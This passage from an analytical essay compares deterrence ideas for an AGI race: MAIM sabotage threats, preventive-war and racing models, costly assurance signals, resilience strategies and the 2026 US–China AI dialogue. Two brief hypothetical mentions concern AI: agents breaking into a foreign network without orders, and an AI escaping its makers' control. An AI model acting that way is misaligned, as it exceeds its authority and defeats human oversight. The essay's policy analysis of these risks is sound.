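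MIRI would draw the line earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are physical and much easier to monitor. An earlier line would also give rivals time to respond, and would make denial easier because a project would still have most of its costs ahead. But the same chips run harmless services, so this line would also delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier lines, and think their proposed inspections could help enforce them.

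### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress in AI |
| Purpose of the response | Retaliation | Prevention |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |
| What has to survive an attack | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to sabotage a new attempt |
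| Evidence needed | Warning or damage, and who attacked | How close the rival is to superintelligence |

Mutual assured destruction and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) share the idea that neither side can gain dominance while the other can still hurt it. But under mutual assured destruction, each side may own as many weapons as it likes as long as it does not use them, while under MAIM, building the technology can be enough to provoke an attack. Mazarr argues that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when stability came from neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. MAIM instead depends on each side being able to strike a rival's project first.

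Protective measures therefore have opposite effects under nuclear deterrence and MAIM. A missile silo or a quiet submarine makes retaliation more certain, which gives both sides less reason to strike. A fortified data centre makes sabotage less likely to work, so a rival may decide to attack before the centre is finished. MAIM therefore requires states to leave some of their most valuable technology exposed to foreign governments. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep advanced AI out of terrorists' hands, which requires good security. A remote site open to missile attack may satisfy both aims, but weak cybersecurity would help spies and thieves as well as saboteurs.

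Vulnerability may not be mutual either. The United States and China both have AI projects that could be sabotaged, but a country such as Russia could threaten those projects while having little of its own to sabotage. Delaney thinks Russia may therefore have more reason than China to attack. Deterring Russia would require some other threat, such as retaliation against its territory, which would raise the problems of deterrence by punishment again.

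Hendrycks and Khoja think it is unhelpful to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. They present it as a way to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement. They are right that prevention doesn't require a second-strike force, as nuclear deterrence does. However, the doubts about monitoring and reliability don't depend on the nuclear comparison. Abecassis's seven conditions apply to deterrence in general, so a preventive threat has to meet them too.

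## Preventive attack, assurance and restraint

Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project and hopes it never has to. A state that expects to be dominated however it behaves has a reason to attack at once, and threats of retaliation may not deter it. A government falling behind in AI could expect this even if no one has threatened it, because it may see the leading state's progress as the danger.

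Suppose the lagging country puts the chance that the leader will dominate it at *q*, and the harm this would do at *H*. An attack on the leader's AI project stops it with probability *s* and costs the attacker *R*, including any retaliation. If a failed attack leaves the danger unchanged, attacking pays when

***s* × *q* × *H* > *R***

The leader can lower *s* by protecting its project, raise *R* by threatening retaliation, or lower *q* by reassuring the other country. Karl Mueller of RAND compares these strategies in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers. *H* is 100 in the hypothetical figures below.

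| What the leader does | *s* | *q* | *R* | Value of attacking, before costs | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Threatens heavy retaliation | 80% | 50% | 45 | 40 | No |
| Protects its project well | 30% | 50% | 20 | 15 | No |
| Gives a convincing promise of restraint | 80% | 20% | 20 | 16 | No |
| Does a little of each | 60% | 40% | 25 | 24 | No |

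Retaliation is the hardest to rely on alone. The leading country has to know who attacked it, and Mueller points out that a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination could remain covert. If the lagging country is also certain that the leader will otherwise dominate it, an attack with an 80% chance of preventing this is worth 80% as much to it as escaping domination for certain. To deter the attack, retaliation has to threaten harm that outweighs that gain.

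### Why a fast-rising rival invites attack

Two countries that would both lose by fighting can usually find a bargain that each prefers to war. A rapid shift in power can prevent such a bargain even when neither government misjudges the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell for the standard version of this argument.

Suppose two countries, one of them declining, have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes everything in both years. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning, and the war would cost it 20, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20, or 120. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most 100 this year. By next year its chance of winning will have fallen to 10%, so war would no longer be worth the cost and the rival would have no need to give it anything.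 Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining country, so it fights.

If the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could still insist on 40 next year. Peace would then be worth up to 140 to it, so a bargain would be possible. The war in the first case happens because the rising country can't commit to sharing what it will later be strong enough to keep.

German generals made a similar argument in 1914, when they expected Russian rearmament to put victory out of reach within a few years. But governments often decide against preventive attack. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, but the United States let China test its first bomb in October 1964 and has tolerated its nuclear arsenal since.

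Contributors to the collection disagree about whether a faster AI race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Powell's logic supports Brundage on speed, because a slower shift in power leaves more room for a bargain. Kreps's case seems to depend more on transparency than on speed, because a fast race in secret would combine a sudden shift with the uncertainty she fears.

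Estimates of how likely a preventive attack is vary widely. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a 2025 article by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. According to its title, AI could cause the next big war in six ways but "probably won't".

Much depends on what leaders believe about *q* and *H*. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants advised the US government on its response to an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants risk nothing by giving advice in an exercise, but the results suggest that belief in a decisive lead could itself make conflict more likely.

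### Racing despite the danger

A country that is close behind its rival can also try to finish first. David Tan, a finance scholar, models this choice in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). He uses "preemption" as economists do, to mean deploying a technology before a competitor does, not attacking the competitor.

He compares the AGI race with a nuclear stand-off. In the stand-off, a first strike costs *I* to carry out. With probability *π* it disarms the enemy and wins a prize *V*, and otherwise the attacker suffers retaliation costing *D*. Waiting is worth zero, because the peace continues. Striking is exactly as good as waiting when

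*π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I* = 0

so the smallest prize that justifies a strike is

***V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π***

In the AGI race, *π* is the chance that the AI is safe and *D* is the cost to each country if it is not. The country that deploys first has the same payoff as the nuclear attacker. But a country that waits is no longer safe, because its rival deploys instead and an unsafe AI harms everyone. Waiting is worth −(1 − *π*) × *D*. This loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, which leaves

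***V\** = *I* / *π***

The table sets *I* at 1 and *D* at 100.

| *π* | Prize that justifies a nuclear first strike | Prize that justifies deploying AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 10 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |

If *D* doubles, the nuclear figure for a *π* of 50% rises to 202, while the AGI figure stays at 2. Tan calls the gap between the two columns the "suicide region". If the AI has an even chance of being safe and the prize is 50, the expected value is −26 for deploying it and −50 for waiting. A rational government therefore deploys the AI, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built one.

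A serious accident would therefore not slow the race just by persuading governments that *D* is larger than they thought. It could even speed the race up if each government believes that it is the more careful one. A country that puts the chance of a safe AI at 90% if it deploys first, and at 80% if its rival does, can avoid an expected loss of 10 by spending 1, so it would deploy even an AI that brought it no other benefit. A country that thought its rival was safer by the same margin would deploy first only for a prize of at least about 14.

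The contrast with nuclear weapons comes almost entirely from Tan's assumption that a nuclear rival stays at peace if the government waits, whereas the rival in the AGI case is certain to deploy. If the AGI rival deploys only with probability *r*, the required prize becomes (*I* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*. With a *π* of 50%, this is 2 when *r* is 100%, 12 when *r* is 90% and 52 when *r* is 50%. A government that thinks its rival might also hold back therefore has some reason for caution, which grows with the size of the catastrophe. Likewise, a nuclear power that was certain of being attacked would have little to lose by striking first.

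### Does the winner take everything?

Tan also assumes that whoever deploys a safe AGI first dominates completely and leaves the other country with almost nothing. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a country with huge economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that reinforce themselves from those that bring only temporary gains. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon to spread AI through countries' economies rather than a sprint to invent it.

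Tan's result still holds if the countries share some of the prize. If the country that comes second gets a share *S*, the required prize is *I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*). When *π* is 90%, giving the second country a quarter raises the required prize from 1.1 to only 2.2. The suicide region disappears only when the second country's share reaches about 48%, because below that a country still gains a good deal by coming first.

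The assumption matters more for preventive attack. In the first row of the earlier table, reducing the harm of falling behind from 100 to 40 lowers the value of an attack from 40 to 16, less than its cost. A government that expects to survive a rival's victory may still race but has much less reason to start a war.

Tan suggests a treaty to share the winner's gains, or a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys an AI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to produce the best outcome for both countries, and he accepts that nobody could post that much. A smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments. Both ideas require someone who can make a superpower pay after it has won.

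He also recommends inspections, which could assure each country that its rival is years from success. Near the end of the race, however, a country that learns from inspections that its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### When caution becomes possible

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI. The other still benefits by adopting it, though the winner's payoff depends on getting there first.

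In the following simplified example, the winner gets 10 and the other country gets 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone is sure to win. An AGI built in haste lowers both countries' payoffs. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Extra cost of 2 | Extra cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 8 | 5 |
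| Only its rival accelerates | 0 | −3 |
| Both accelerate | 4 | 1 |

With an extra cost of 2, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and end up with 4 instead of 6, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. With an extra cost of 5, a country does better by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same. Two outcomes are then stable, one where both hold back and one where both accelerate, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects of the other. This matches the RAND finding that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, although countries may still race.

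The last two rows show Tan's cancellation. Once the rival has accelerated, a country gains 4 by accelerating too, however large the extra cost. Tan models a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues model two countries deciding whether to start one. The models therefore conflict less than their conclusions do, and both give a reason to offer assurances early.

Neither model lets a country attack its rival, and both treat the two countries as equally able to win. A government too far behind to finish first can't choose to race in Tan's sense, so it may see an attack as the only way to avoid defeat.

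### Promising not to abuse a lead

Patell and Guest, who work at the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an AI lead to threaten their survival. They reverse Fearon's game, in which a defender tries to show that it will fight. In their version:

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but its rival knows only the odds. The leader sends a signal.
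2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely. It then either abuses this advantage or refrains.

Suppose each side loses 20 in a preventive war, and the rival loses 100 if the leader dominates it. An aggressive leader gains 50 by dominating, and a restrained one gains nothing.

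| Signal | When the leader bears the cost | Does it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it abuses its lead | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | In future, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it recovers the cost by refraining | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |

Sunk costs fail here because an aggressive leader will accept larger ones than a restrained leader. The restrained leader will give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one will give up as much as 70, since it also wants the 50 that comes from dominating later. The leader with the most to gain by signalling is therefore lying, whereas in the earlier island example it was the resolute defender, who was telling the truth.

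The two effective signals work by changing what an aggressive leader would do. They usually don't reveal which kind of leader sent them, because both kinds send the same signal and then refrain. The exception is when an aggressive leader fears that its rival would catch up, and so would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it couldn't use. A penalty of 70 or more could then separate the two kinds of leader.

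It is hard to find a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it, and a country that dominated the world might not care what other governments thought. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Makito Takei in which the prospect of reputational damage made assurances more credible, but it is hard to know whether that finding would hold when the prize is world dominance. Financial penalties may not work either, because a sum that seems vast today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

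Patell and Guest suggest computing power as a deposit that would keep its value better. The United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to capture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked its rival. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the arrangement is far outside normal policy and that Washington would be very unlikely to accept it now.

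Other proposals are to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. A rival would need to verify that nobody could remove these limits and that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere. AI could also produce ordinary scientific discoveries that the United States later turned into weapons.

More modest steps include requiring Congress to approve a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter, because one earlier bill covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

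A restrained government may also become aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the chance of this is *p*, Patell and Guest find that the rival should attack when *p* exceeds the harm of war divided by the harm of domination, or 20% in the example. This problem is narrower than they suggest. A penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive leader would also restrain a government that became aggressive later, unless the new government valued domination more. Promises that rely on a particular president's good intentions are much more vulnerable to a change of government.

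Assurance looks more promising when the rival is uncertain about the future. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States will get it and an 80% chance that Washington would abuse it. The chance of being dominated is then 24%, just above the 20% at which war makes sense. If American assurances reduce the last estimate from 80% to 60%, the chance of being dominated falls to 18% and the rival holds back. A fairly weak signal can therefore be enough when the danger is speculative, but it would do little for a government that is sure AI can give a decisive advantage and that the United States will get it.

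### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare its whole society for disruption. It would disperse and defend data centres, strengthen cybersecurity and protect its ability to retaliate.

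Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He argues that promises can support further steps, and resilience protects a country if the promises fail. A harder objection is that his proposal depends on AI progress being gradual, as he expects. If one country automated AI research and pulled ahead within months, its rival might stop believing the promise when it mattered most. Better intelligence can also cause alarm, since the spying needed to follow a rival's project can look like preparation for sabotage.

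In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy centred on resilience, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these evolve. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep options open for later leaders, rather than to win the AI race or slow it. They draw inspiration from the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Other RAND work from 2026 adds that a country that manages AI risks well might do better in the long run than the one that wins the race.

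Rideout is attractive because it works without trust. Protecting a data centre lowers *s* whether or not China believes Washington, and it also helps against criminals. But it does not lower *q*. A rival that fears American dominance may fear it more once the project is too well protected to stop. Measures to counter a rival's forces could also look like preparation for an attack.

Unfinished defences also give a rival a reason to attack early, as they do under MAIM. In the first row of the earlier table, an attack is worth 40 and costs 20, but it will no longer be worthwhile next year if new defences reduce its chance of success to 30%. A government can reduce this danger by starting its defences early, while nobody thinks that AGI is close, and by combining them with assurances. Resilience is also of limited use against an AI that escapes its makers' control, because backup data centres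 don't protect a population from a disaster that affects everyone.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's most valuable secrets. To make assurances easier to check, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts, but a state that wanted to hide a military project would have an obvious reason not to mark it.

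### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The governments plan another exchange by November. By early October, neither government appeared to have reported using the channel or reaching any agreement through the dialogue.

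An incident channel could still help with one part of assurance. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, American officials could use the channel to explain this before China decided how to respond. Chinese officials would have to judge whether to believe the explanation, and both governments would have to be willing to answer calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

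Neither country can learn from the channel what its rival would do with a decisive lead. Both have made general promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, a pledge that many American officials doubt. But neither government appears to have publicly promised to leave the other's AI projects alone, as Mazarr suggests, or not to use superior AI to threaten the other's survival.

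Trump said in the days after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The United States could still promise restraint, since a country can develop AI quickly and promise not to use it against others. Without such a promise, Chinese officials can estimate *q* only from American behaviour.
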